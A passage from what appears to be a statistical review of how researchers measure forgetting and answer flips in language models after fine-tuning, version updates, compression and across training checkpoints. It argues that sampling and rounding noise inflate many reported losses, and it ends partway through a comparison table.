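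Across subjects, the two measures were highly correlated, which Harmon and colleagues take as evidence that their correction captures lasting losses. The correlation supports their ranking of subjects and models, but it is weaker evidence of the size of the losses, because two measures can rise and fall together while one is consistently too high. Noise could also strengthen the correlation, since a subject on which a model often guesses will have more false losses on both measures. The stricter measure also misses many smaller declines. If a question's pass rate falls from 60% to 40%, there is only a 13% chance that the old model gets it right twice and the new model gets it wrong twice.

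One model in the study, INTELLECT-2, is close to an unchanged-model baseline. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning barely changed this 32-billion-parameter model, because its scores hardly rose even on the mathematics tests that the training targeted. It lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4% after the correction. On the written mathematics problems, which involve little guessing, it lost 4.0% and gained 6.1%.

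If those 1.3% are all noise, the know-or-guess model predicts too much noise for a model this capable. INTELLECT-2 started with an estimated 79% of answers truly known, and random guessing on the rest would have left a loss of about 3% after the correction. Its wrong answers were evidently more consistent than guesses. Other 32-billion-parameter models that received light reasoning training lost 2.6% (LIMO v1), 3.0% (LIMO v2) and 3.9% (s1.1). If they were as consistent as INTELLECT-2, noise would account for a third to a half of those losses. The share could well be higher because their starting model was less accurate.

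Noise may also contribute to the finding that larger models forget less. Losses in the s1.1 series fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. But the larger model also started with a higher score, and a model that gets more questions right usually has fewer questions on which its answer changes from one attempt to the next.

### The Lost Score

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, examined 13 reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their Lost Score is the negative flip rate, the percentage of test questions that the starting model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model answered incorrectly. Averaged over three tests, it ranged from 6.1% for Bespoke-Stratos-32B to 16.0% for S1.1-1.5B, with a mean of 9.5%. They call the starting models "base" models, but all of them had already been instruction-tuned or trained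 on a stronger model's reasoning.

Each model answered each question once, with greedy decoding, which Li and colleagues chose to limit random variation. A single greedy answer doesn't show how strongly the model favored that answer. They did not report positive flips, but we can calculate them by adding the change in accuracy to the negative flips. On average, the 13 models gained about 14.6 points from positive flips and lost 9.5 from negative flips.

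| Fine-tuned model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 35.4% | 36.9% | 15.7% | 17.2% |
| Still-1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 35.4% | 34.8% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
| II-thought-1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 35.4% | 34.3% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | OlympiadBench | 42.5% | 56.6% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| S1.1-1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 10.6% |

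Most of the models have their largest Lost Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. DeepScaleR-1.5B, Still-1.5B and II-thought-1.5B share a starting model, which scored 35.4% on this test. If that model knew some answers and guessed the others, two independent runs would produce negative flips on (1 − 0.354)/4, or 16.2%, of the questions. The three models' Lost Scores are 15.7%, 17.2% and 16.7%. Their gains are nearly as large as their losses, so these results closely match what guessing would produce without any learning or forgetting.

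Greedy decoding doesn't rule out that explanation. An unchanged model would usually repeat its guess, but fine-tuning can change which of several nearly tied options the model picks, and the new guess may be almost unrelated to the old one. The model couldn't reliably answer the questions it loses this way, and it gains about as many others the same way.

The losses on MATH-500 are smaller, with eight of the 13 models losing between 2.4% and 4.2%. The unchanged Qwen3-8B in Xu and colleagues' greedy test lost 4.5% of 200 such problems. That test used a different model and system, so it gives only a rough idea of the noise in Li and colleagues' tests. Still, a 3% loss on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

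S1.1-1.5B is a clearer case of damage. Its accuracy fell on all three tests, and on MATH-500 it lost about 96 problems while gaining 53. By the sign test, that difference is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, so the drop in accuracy under greedy decoding is real. However, the 96 lost problems probably include many that the starting model could solve only some of the time.

Li and colleagues also drew eight answers per question from some models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and counted a question as solved if any of the eight was right. Substantial Lost Scores remained, so a single unlucky answer cannot explain every loss. But luck still affects whether a model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, especially at pass rates near 8%, where the chance of doing so is about one half. Using all eight answers to estimate each pass rate would have been more informative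 than reducing them to one success or failure.

### Which questions flip

If noise causes many of the flips, they should occur mostly on questions where the old model was unsure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It covers six updates between open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Each version gave one greedy answer to every question in six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

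They tried to predict which of the old model's right answers would turn wrong. One predictor was the old model's confidence, which they evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen flipped question as riskier than a randomly chosen one that stayed right. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Type | AUROC of low old-model confidence, five updates |
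|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple choice | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA | multiple choice | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K | simpler mathematics | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH | harder mathematics | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval | programming | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP | programming | 0.48–0.70 |

(The sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, gave inconsistent results. Sheng and Lu treat it separately because the new model was so much stronger.)

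Low confidence predicts flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions and poorly on programming. Sheng and Lu conclude that difficulty for the old model explains only part of the flips. Their two definitions of confidence don't support treating the unexplained flips as real damage.

Confidence on a multiple-choice question here means the probability the model assigns to its top option. The analysis covers only questions the old model got right, where the top option is the correct one. Confidence therefore equals the pass rate the old model would have if it sampled its answers at temperature 1. The high AUROC on MMLU-Pro means that flips cluster on questions with lower pass rates, as a selection artifact would produce. Real damage could produce the same pattern, though, if training disturbs weakly held knowledge first.

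For mathematics and programming, confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. This measures how predictable the text was, but a model can write predictable code that fails its tests, or solve a problem every time with different wording. The weak results for programming could therefore mean that the flips were real, or that this kind of confidence is a poor guide to the pass rate. Each HumanEval update also had only 10 to 17 negative flips, which adds to the uncertainty. Sampling repeated answers from the old model would measure the pass rate directly.

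Sheng and Lu found that 277 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions went from right to wrong between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a negative flip rate of 9.2%. Their reported accuracy change implies that about 260 went from wrong to right. Cacioli's pass rates on questions from the same benchmark at temperature 0.7 imply that two runs of the same model would have a negative flip rate of 5.1% for Llama 3 8B and 6.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is loose because Sheng and Lu used greedy decoding and had the models choose an option immediately. It still suggests that questions the models already answered inconsistently could account for more than half of the flips.

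Sheng and Lu calculate their flip rate as a share of the questions the old model got right, rather than all questions. Weak models look especially fragile by this measure. Mistral v0.2 solved 449 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and its successor failed 248 of those 449, a flip rate of 55.2%, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. At the other extreme, Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of the GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

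Much of that contrast would appear without any forgetting, because many of a weak model's successes on a hard test are lucky. If pass rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang proposed, an unchanged model with accuracy m that samples new answers will fail a fraction (1 − m)/2 of the questions it previously got right. That is about 46% for a model with Mistral's accuracy of roughly 9%, and about 5% for one with Qwen2.5's 91%.

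### Methods for reducing flips

Several research groups have tried to prevent flips as well as count them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did so for preference alignment in *FlipGuard*. They trained Mistral 7B, or ChatGLM3-6B for a Chinese dataset, on good responses, then aligned it with one of two standard methods, PPO or DPO. In PPO, the model writes responses and learns from the scores of a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In DPO, the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

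Zhu and colleagues count a negative flip when a judge, either a reward model or a large language model, prefers the earlier model's response to the aligned model's. The share of prompts on which the judge prefers the aligned model, which they call the win rate, serves as the positive flip rate. The remaining prompts are ties. The next table gives their results with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Dataset and method | Lost | Won | Lost with FlipGuard | Won with FlipGuard |
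|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 26.5% | 32.2% | 24.1% | 36.4% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 39.9% | 35.4% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 24.1% | 56.0% | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 32.2% | 50.0% | 28.3% | 44.1% |
| Summarization, PPO | 38.2% | 18.6% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| Summarization, DPO | 48.2% | 27.2% | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| CVALUES (Chinese), PPO | 20.1% | 59.7% | 16.1% | 64.9% |
| CVALUES (Chinese), DPO | 53.6% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 51.4% |

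These flip rates are far higher than the ones for right-or-wrong questions, in large part because a good response still counts as a negative flip if it is worse than the earlier one. If an unchanged model wrote two different responses to every prompt, the second would lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. For PPO on UltraFeedback, 58.7% of comparisons had a winner, so an unchanged model with the same number of ties would lose about 29%. The aligned model lost 26.5%, which alone is not evidence that alignment made any particular response worse.

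Other rows do show a decline. On the summarization data, the PPO model lost 38.2% of comparisons and won only 18.6%, a gap that noise can't explain. The negative flip rate also depends heavily on the judge. For DPO on UltraFeedback, it was 55.9% with the reward model as judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% with Llama 3 70B.

FlipGuard adds a penalty during training whenever it detects a negative flip. With PPO, it compares the rewards for the new and earlier models' responses to the same prompt. If the earlier model's response scores higher by more than a small margin, the penalty pushes the new model towards that response. Some of these flips will be due to chance, because another pair of responses from the same models might have scored in the opposite order.

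FlipGuard's success is not evidence that the flips it detected were real losses, because the method could work even if all of them were due to chance. In effect, it uses the reward model to pick the better of two responses, and trains on that response if it came from the earlier model. Learning from the better of two responses can improve a model whether or not it had forgotten anything.

With DPO, FlipGuard instead checks whether the new model assigns a lower probability than the earlier model to the preferred response in the training data. This calculation involves no random sampling, so it avoids the selection artifact. But a model can become less likely to write one particular response without its responses getting worse.

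Regression to the mean does not explain the improvements in the table, because Zhu and colleagues didn't select the test prompts based on earlier flips. In seven of the eight rows, the margin of wins over losses grew, which suggests that the responses got better by the judge's standards. The exception is DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses. This row would look like an improvement if only negative flips were reported, because losses fell from 32.2% to 28.3%. But wins fell further, from 50.0% to 44.1%, and ties became more common.

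*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) trains a compatibility adapter between model versions, according to Sheng and Lu. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Comparing flip counts with and without the adapter on a full test set does not involve selecting questions by their results, so a lower count would not be regression to the mean. The adapter might lower the count by restoring abilities that the update damaged, or by making the new version copy the old one's answers, including its lucky guesses. Copying removes positive flips as well as negative ones, so researchers need both counts to distinguish these causes.

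Sheng and Lu tried a remedy that requires no further training. They sent the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk of a flip back to the old model and used the new model for the rest. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, using the new model's low confidence to predict risk caught 40% of the negative flips on GSM8K. Using differences between the two versions caught 26.7%, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

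Only one of their three examples produced a clear net gain. For the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval, the fallback repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or 3 problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu acknowledge that they chose the signal for this example after seeing the results. It had the largest advantage over confidence of any signal they tested on the programming problems. The winner's curse applies, so the gain would probably be smaller on new problems.

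## Repeated answers from unchanged and updated models

Repeated answers are a more direct way to check how much of a flip count is noise. Running the old model twice shows how many questions flip without any update, and running both versions many times shows whether the pass rate on a question differs between them.

### Rerunning an unchanged model

Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on instruction-following questions, using GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and one of 42 results changed, for the worse. In their main run on the same questions, an edited prompt changed ten results, six for the better and four for the worse. Noise might therefore explain about one of the ten. But the two runs started from different prompts, and one change in 42 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 13%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 4, 3 and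 4 in three runs with the same prompt. More individual results could have changed than these totals show, because gains and losses cancel out.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with exactly the same command, using greedy decoding on six tests with 25,282 questions in total. On the second run, 163 right answers became wrong and 168 wrong answers became right.

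All but three of those flips were on MATH, which supplied only 5,000 of the questions. The model solved 2,261 MATH problems on the first run and failed 162 of them (7%) on the second. None of the 19,741 results on the four multiple-choice tests changed. The software scores those tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so there is no long answer over which a small difference between runs could grow.

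Kübler and colleagues also made changes that should have no effect in theory, such as running the model on a different type of GPU chip. Finally, they tested compressed versions of the model, which store some of its numbers in fewer bits.

| What changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
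| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 points |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
| Weights and calculations in 8 bits | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| Attention calculations and their stored data in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| Weights in 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points |

The total number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. The first 8-bit version in the table had 1,095 new failures but was as accurate as the original. The second had nearly the same number of flips but a real loss of accuracy, which Kübler and colleagues could distinguish from chance because its losses outnumbered its gains by 199.

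### Rounding and batch size

The flips under greedy decoding come from rounding, and the amount of rounding depends on the number format. Most language models run in 16-bit formats, commonly bfloat16, which stores only 7 bits of a number's fractional part, too few to distinguish 1.00012 from 1. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 bits.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding. In bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points, or nearly three problems. In FP32 it didn't vary. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the four models' standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.6 points in bfloat16 and at most 0.23 points in FP32. In one example, "know" was about 6 percentage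 points more likely than "have" as the next word in one setup, but "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a point in another, and the two answers differed from there.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect one token at a time in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they processed each text alone, two identical runs gave the same preferred next token at all 32,640 positions. Processing the same texts in batches of 32 changed the preferred token at 62 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the top two tokens were nearly tied. In FP32, batching did not change the preferred token at any position.

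A rate of 0.2% per token adds up over a long answer. If flips are independent, a 400-token answer has about a 55% chance of containing at least one, compared with 1% for a five-token answer. Kübler and colleagues' results show the effect of length on a single test, MMLU-Pro. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 10.3% of the results when it only had to rank the options and 20.6% when it wrote out its answers.

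A researcher can easily miss this variation by repeating a test under fixed conditions, so a rerun with no flips is good evidence only about the setup that produced it. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that the main reason nearly all hosted models vary, whether they run on GPUs or other chips, is that load changes, and batch size changes with it. But changing the batch size doesn't always affect the results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size they tried, while at 384 tokens some batch sizes altered more than half of the gaps between the top two tokens.

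Training can also change how often a model reaches a near tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models to give their first choice a wider lead. On the mathematics test GSM8K, this reduced the share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. A baseline from repeated runs of the old model may therefore not fit the new one, so researchers should measure a baseline for each.

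### Small changes in the weights

Keeping the batch size and hardware fixed, or using FP32, can make greedy answers almost perfectly repeatable, which brings the unchanged model's baseline rate of changed answers close to zero. An update can still change answers throughout the test where the model's top choices were nearly tied.

An identical rerun can be a misleading baseline. The 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 had 1,095 losses, and the identical rerun had 163. The difference of 932 would look like real losses, but the model's accuracy did not fall. For greedy decoding, a harmless change to the weights would be a more realistic baseline.

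*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why small changes cause so many flips. When the weights change slightly, the gap between the top two tokens shifts roughly in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's predicted probabilities have moved, grows with the square of the change. A weight change one tenth as large therefore cuts the divergence about a hundredfold but the number of flips only about tenfold. Real models follow this rule loosely, but two versions can still look almost identical by their average divergence and disagree on many individual answers.

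Further training can amplify a tiny difference between two copies of a model. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ to a partly trained model's weights, then trained the altered and unaltered copies for another 200 steps. The two had similar average prediction errors but disagreed on 35.7% of top predicted tokens and 16.2% of benchmark answers. The researchers chose a checkpoint at which the model was especially sensitive, and their experiments covered pre-training in models of up to about a billion parameters. If post-training behaves similarly, two runs of the same recipe could produce different lists of "forgotten" questions.

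When two tokens are nearly tied, which one wins can be close to arbitrary. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) maps the winning token around an artificially created tie and finds a fragmented pattern, in which tiny changes switch the winner back and forth.

Repeating the greedy answer does not expose this kind of flip, because the new model will fail the question every time. Sampling at a higher temperature is more informative, because a model will usually pass a question that depends on a near tie in some samples and fail it in others. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times at temperature 0.3 on the written version of MMLU-Pro. Nearly half of the questions had the same result all ten times. The other questions, whose results varied, accounted for 2,116 (86%) of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit compression and 1,662 (89%) of the 1,864 flips caused by 8-bit attention.

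Most of the flips therefore occurred on questions that the original model already answered inconsistently. These flips can still reflect a real decline, because inconsistent answers can become even less reliable, and both kinds of compression also lowered average accuracy across the six tests.

### Answers that the grader cannot read

A long answer can also hit a length limit, and a grader then usually marks it wrong. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), changing only the layout of the batch changed 10% to 22% of the sampled answers from three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All 132 changed answers were on problems where the model ran out of tokens in at least one layout. No answer changed in the 477 cases where the model finished in both layouts. The limits were tight, at 1,536 steps for reasoning and 256 tokens for the answer, but changing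 the layout still changed 17% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers in a rerun with 4,096 reasoning steps.

A systematic change in the form of the answers can produce far more false losses than rounding does. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three programs that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a score, using the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, throughout. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the original prompt asked for an answer and its citations in JSON. The programs were rewarded only for correct answers, so Han and Kim checked whether the citations got worse.

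The citations got much worse by the criteria Han and Kim had registered in advance. The rewritten prompts raised the share of correct answers from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but also produced 1,110 new citation violations across nine runs of 450 questions. When Han and Kim looked at the answers, they saw that the grader had found no JSON to read in 1,092 of these cases (98.4%). The rewritten prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning first, and a 200-token limit cut it off before it reached the answer.

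Han and Kim ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and every response was readable. Citation violations were now slightly rarer than under the original prompt. The model was also supposed to reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain the answer. With the tight limit, the rate at which it did so appeared to fall from 89% to between 22% and 58%, but with the longer limit it was 88% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but the second run is strong evidence for their explanation.

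These losses were not random. Two runs of the original prompt differed by at most 0.7% on any requirement, and ten more answers under the 200-token limit would probably have confirmed most of the violations. A user with the same limit would see real failures too, but these failures don't show that the model had become worse at citing its sources. Post-training that makes answers longer could give the same false impression, so researchers need to read a sample of the flagged answers as well as rerun the prompts.

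### Ten answers per question

Cacioli's study comes closest to measuring how many flips persist across repeated answers. It compares models before and after two updates, from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B, with Qwen3's separate reasoning mode turned off. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at temperature 0.7, giving 80,000 answers in total. The questions were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. The models had been compressed to about five bits per weight.

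Cacioli borrowed a method from clinical psychology called the Reliable Change Index. Jacobson and Truax proposed it in 1991 for judging whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. In Cacioli's version, the questions take the place of patients:

1. Estimate each pass rate from the ten answers. Seven right answers give a score of 0.7.
2. Estimate the reliability of these scores. Cacioli splits the ten answers at random into two sets of five and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. The formula 2r/(1 + r) then gives the reliability of all ten answers. The median over 1,000 random splits is 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
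3. Multiply the standard deviation of the scores by √(1 − reliability) to get each model's measurement error, which is 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
4. Combine the two errors. For the Llama update, √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide the change in a question's score by the combined error. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

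If Llama 3 solved a question seven times out of ten and Llama 3.1 solved it four times, the index is −0.3/0.085, or about −3.5, and performance on that question counts as worse. The threshold for a change to count is 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so the number of correct answers out of ten has to change by at least two.

| Update | Reliably better | Reliably worse | No reliable change | Change in average accuracy |
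|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% | +2.8 points |

Among the questions that Cacioli counted as changed, the median shift was 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, so many Qwen results went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, or the reverse. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen3 did the same in law, while both had more gains than losses in the other three subjects. Pure noise would not favour particular subjects in this way. These were new versions of each model family, so the updates may have included more than post-training.

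### One error for every question

The index uses the same standard error for every question in an update, but random variation depends on the question's pass rate. If both versions of the model have a true pass rate of p on a question and each answers it ten times, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/10). At a pass rate of 50%, that is 0.22, more than twice the 0.085 that Cacioli used for Llama.

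The next table gives the chance that an unchanged question's score moves by at least two or three answers out of ten. A test at the usual threshold of 1.96 should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Pass rate of both versions | Standard error of the difference | Moves by at least 2 in 10 | Moves by at least 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 50% | 26% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 46% | 22% |
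| 90% | 0.13 | 24% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 11% | 1% |

The stated rule would count half of the unchanged questions with a 50% pass rate as reliably changed. The single error is so small because it is an average, and most MMLU-Pro questions are ones these models nearly always or never get right. Cacioli reports that using separate errors for different levels of difficulty counted even more changes as reliable, and concludes that the single error is conservative. That doesn't follow, because a separate error would be tiny on very easy and very hard questions, so a shift of a single answer might be enough to count.

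Cacioli's totals for Llama also disagree. The percentages for the full test correspond to 426 changed questions (220 better and 206 worse), but elsewhere the paper gives 591 (321 better and 270 worse). Cacioli probably used two different values for the error. The published value of 0.085 fits the spread of scores among the 952 questions left after removing those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The same formula applied to all 2,000 questions gives about 0.106, which raises the threshold to about 0.21, so a question must move by three answers to count. For Qwen, both calculations require a move of two answers, and the totals agree.

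The results by difficulty fit the stricter rule. Llama 3 solved 187 of the 952 questions at least eight times out of ten. Of these, 105 got reliably worse. None got reliably better, which was inevitable because a reliable change requires a difference of at least three answers and these questions could gain at most two. Some of the decline is regression to the mean, as Cacioli acknowledges, because the same ten answers determined both which questions counted as easy and how far they fell.

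To check whether the changes exceeded chance, Cacioli randomly swapped the labels of the old and new versions 1,000 times. In 95% of these trials, at most 229 questions improved for Llama and 299 for Qwen, and the limits for declines were the same. But swapping the labels on a question only reverses the direction of its change, so the number of changed questions stays the same. These limits match what coin tosses would give for 426 and 560 changed questions, so the procedure appears to test whether changes favoured one direction, not whether there were more of them than noise would produce.

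Cacioli concludes that Llama's improvements and declines both exceeded chance. That conclusion compares 321 improvements and 270 declines, counted under the looser rule, with a chance limit of 229. Under the same rule as the limit, there are 220 improvements and 206 declines, both below it.

If pass rates follow a U-shaped curve with the accuracy and single-answer reliability that Cacioli measured for Llama 3.1, two sets of ten answers from that unchanged model would differ by at least three answers on roughly 110 of the 2,000 questions, and by at least two on roughly 280. Noise could therefore account for about a quarter of the 426 changes of at least three answers, or nearly half of the 591 changes of at least two.

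Chance cannot account for most of the large changes. Between the Llama versions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least four on about 300 questions, whereas chance would produce roughly 40 such changes. Accuracy on many individual questions really did rise or fall, even though average accuracy moved by less than two points.

### Greedy flips checked against repeated answers

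Cacioli also had one greedy answer from each Llama version for 1,997 of the questions, so we can see how many single-answer flips came with a reliable change in the pass rate.

| | Reliable change | No reliable change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy result flipped | 246 | 83 | 329 |
| Greedy result stayed the same | 179 | 1,489 | 1,668 |
| Total | 425 | 1,572 | 1,997 |

Of the 329 questions that greedy scoring flagged as flipped, 83 (25.2%) showed no reliable change. Those 83 are 5.3% of the 1,572 questions without a reliable change, so Cacioli's statement that greedy scoring "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items" uses the wrong denominator.

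This is a fairer test than asking the flagged questions again and comparing the results with the original record. Only the greedy answers determined which questions were flagged, so the list does not favour questions whose scores on the ten sampled answers fell or rose by luck.

The share of losses that are false could differ from 25%, because the 329 flips include gains as well as losses, and the proportion without a reliable change may not be the same for both. The index also makes mistakes in both directions. Cacioli appears to have used the stricter rule here, judging by the total of 425. Under that rule, the index would count about 26% of unchanged coin-flip questions as changed. If all the chance flips were on such questions, the 83 flips without a reliable change would imply about 113 chance flips in total, or 34% of the 329. But some of the 83 may have had a real change of one or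 two answers in ten, too small for the index to count.

Sheng and Lu's flip counts for the same Llama update suggested that more than half of the losses could come from questions the models already answered inconsistently. The two results are compatible, because the pass rate on an inconsistently answered question can also really change. The temperatures also differ between Cacioli's greedy answers (zero) and the repeated ones (0.7), so a flip can repeat every time under greedy decoding even if the pass rate at 0.7 has hardly changed.

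Given those limits, the 25% is evidence only that, for one update to an 8-billion-parameter model on a multiple-choice test, a substantial minority of single-answer flips came with no clear change in the pass rate, while most came with a clear change. That minority would probably be larger after lighter training.

Comparing single answers also misses some real changes. If a question's pass rate falls from 100% to 70%, the greedy answer may well stay right. Cacioli found that 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42.1%) produced no greedy flip. This probably overstates the share of real changes missed, because some of the 179 are likely to be false alarms from the index.

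For the questions that went from right to wrong under greedy decoding, the average difference between the two versions' sampled scores in Cacioli's data would directly estimate the remaining loss at temperature 0.7. This would be more useful than counting how many flips pass a threshold. It would need no error term or cut-off for individual questions, and small declines would count in proportion to their size.

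## Forgetting measured against the best checkpoint during training

Developers save many checkpoints while training a model, and some researchers compare the final model with the best result any checkpoint achieved on each question. This comparison can reveal abilities that the model gained during training and then lost, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. It is also much noisier, because every extra checkpoint is another chance for a lucky answer.

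### Why the best earlier result is too high

Suppose a question has the same pass rate p at every checkpoint, and each of T checkpoints (including the last) answers it once, independently. At least one answer is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T, and the final answer is right with probability p. The question counts as forgotten with a probability equal to the difference, (1 − p) − (1 − p)^T. With two checkpoints, this is p(1 − p), the negative flip rate for an unchanged model.

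| Checkpoints | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 33% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 24% | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| 8 | 47% | 63% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 67% | 50% | 10% |

In a before-and-after comparison, a hard question with a 10% pass rate produces as many false losses as an easy one with a 90% pass rate. With eight checkpoints, the hard question produces nearly five times as many as the easy one. With 100 checkpoints, almost every question that the final model gets wrong counts as forgotten, unless its pass rate is close to zero.

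Positive flips can't offset these losses. The best result on a question is never lower than the final one, so the measured loss is never negative, and noise can only increase it.

Drawing several answers from each checkpoint reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) studies how far the highest of several noisy scores exceeds the true value. Its figures imply that when the errors are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve, the best of two scores is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of ten by 1.54 and the best of 50 by 2.25. A 50% pass rate estimated from eight answers has a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the best of ten such estimates would be about 77% on average.

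The excess is smaller when the scores' errors tend to move together. Viakhirev and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight setups on MMLU-Pro. When all eight setups answered the same 64 questions, the best score overstated the best setup's accuracy by 3 points on average. When each setup answered its own eight questions, the best score overstated it by 19. The smaller sample explains part of the gap, but shared questions also raise or lower all the scores together.

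Picking one checkpoint by its average score on a whole test is therefore fairly safe, because the averages are precise and every checkpoint answers the same questions. Measuring forgetting against the best checkpoint for each question instead requires hundreds of separate maximums, often based on a single answer from each checkpoint.

### Temporal forgetting

Li and colleagues, whose Lost Score compares models before and after training, also tested models during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems. Each model had one run of supervised training on correct solutions and one run of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They saved eight checkpoints per run and tested each with greedy decoding.

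Their Temporal Forgetting Score is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one answered incorrectly. Across three tests, it ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. These figures are shares of all questions, although the abstract of their May 2025 preprint describes them as shares of the final model's errors. As shares of those errors, they would range from about 17% to 75%.

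The next table compares the reported scores for Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO with the scores that eight independent answers from an unchanged model would produce. One baseline assumes every question has the same pass rate, which maximizes the noise at a given accuracy. The other uses Wang's U-shaped curve.

| Test | Final accuracy | Ever correct | Reported forgetting | Baseline, equal pass rates | Baseline, U-shaped curve |
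|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 59% | 31% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 26% | 20% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 63% | 30% |

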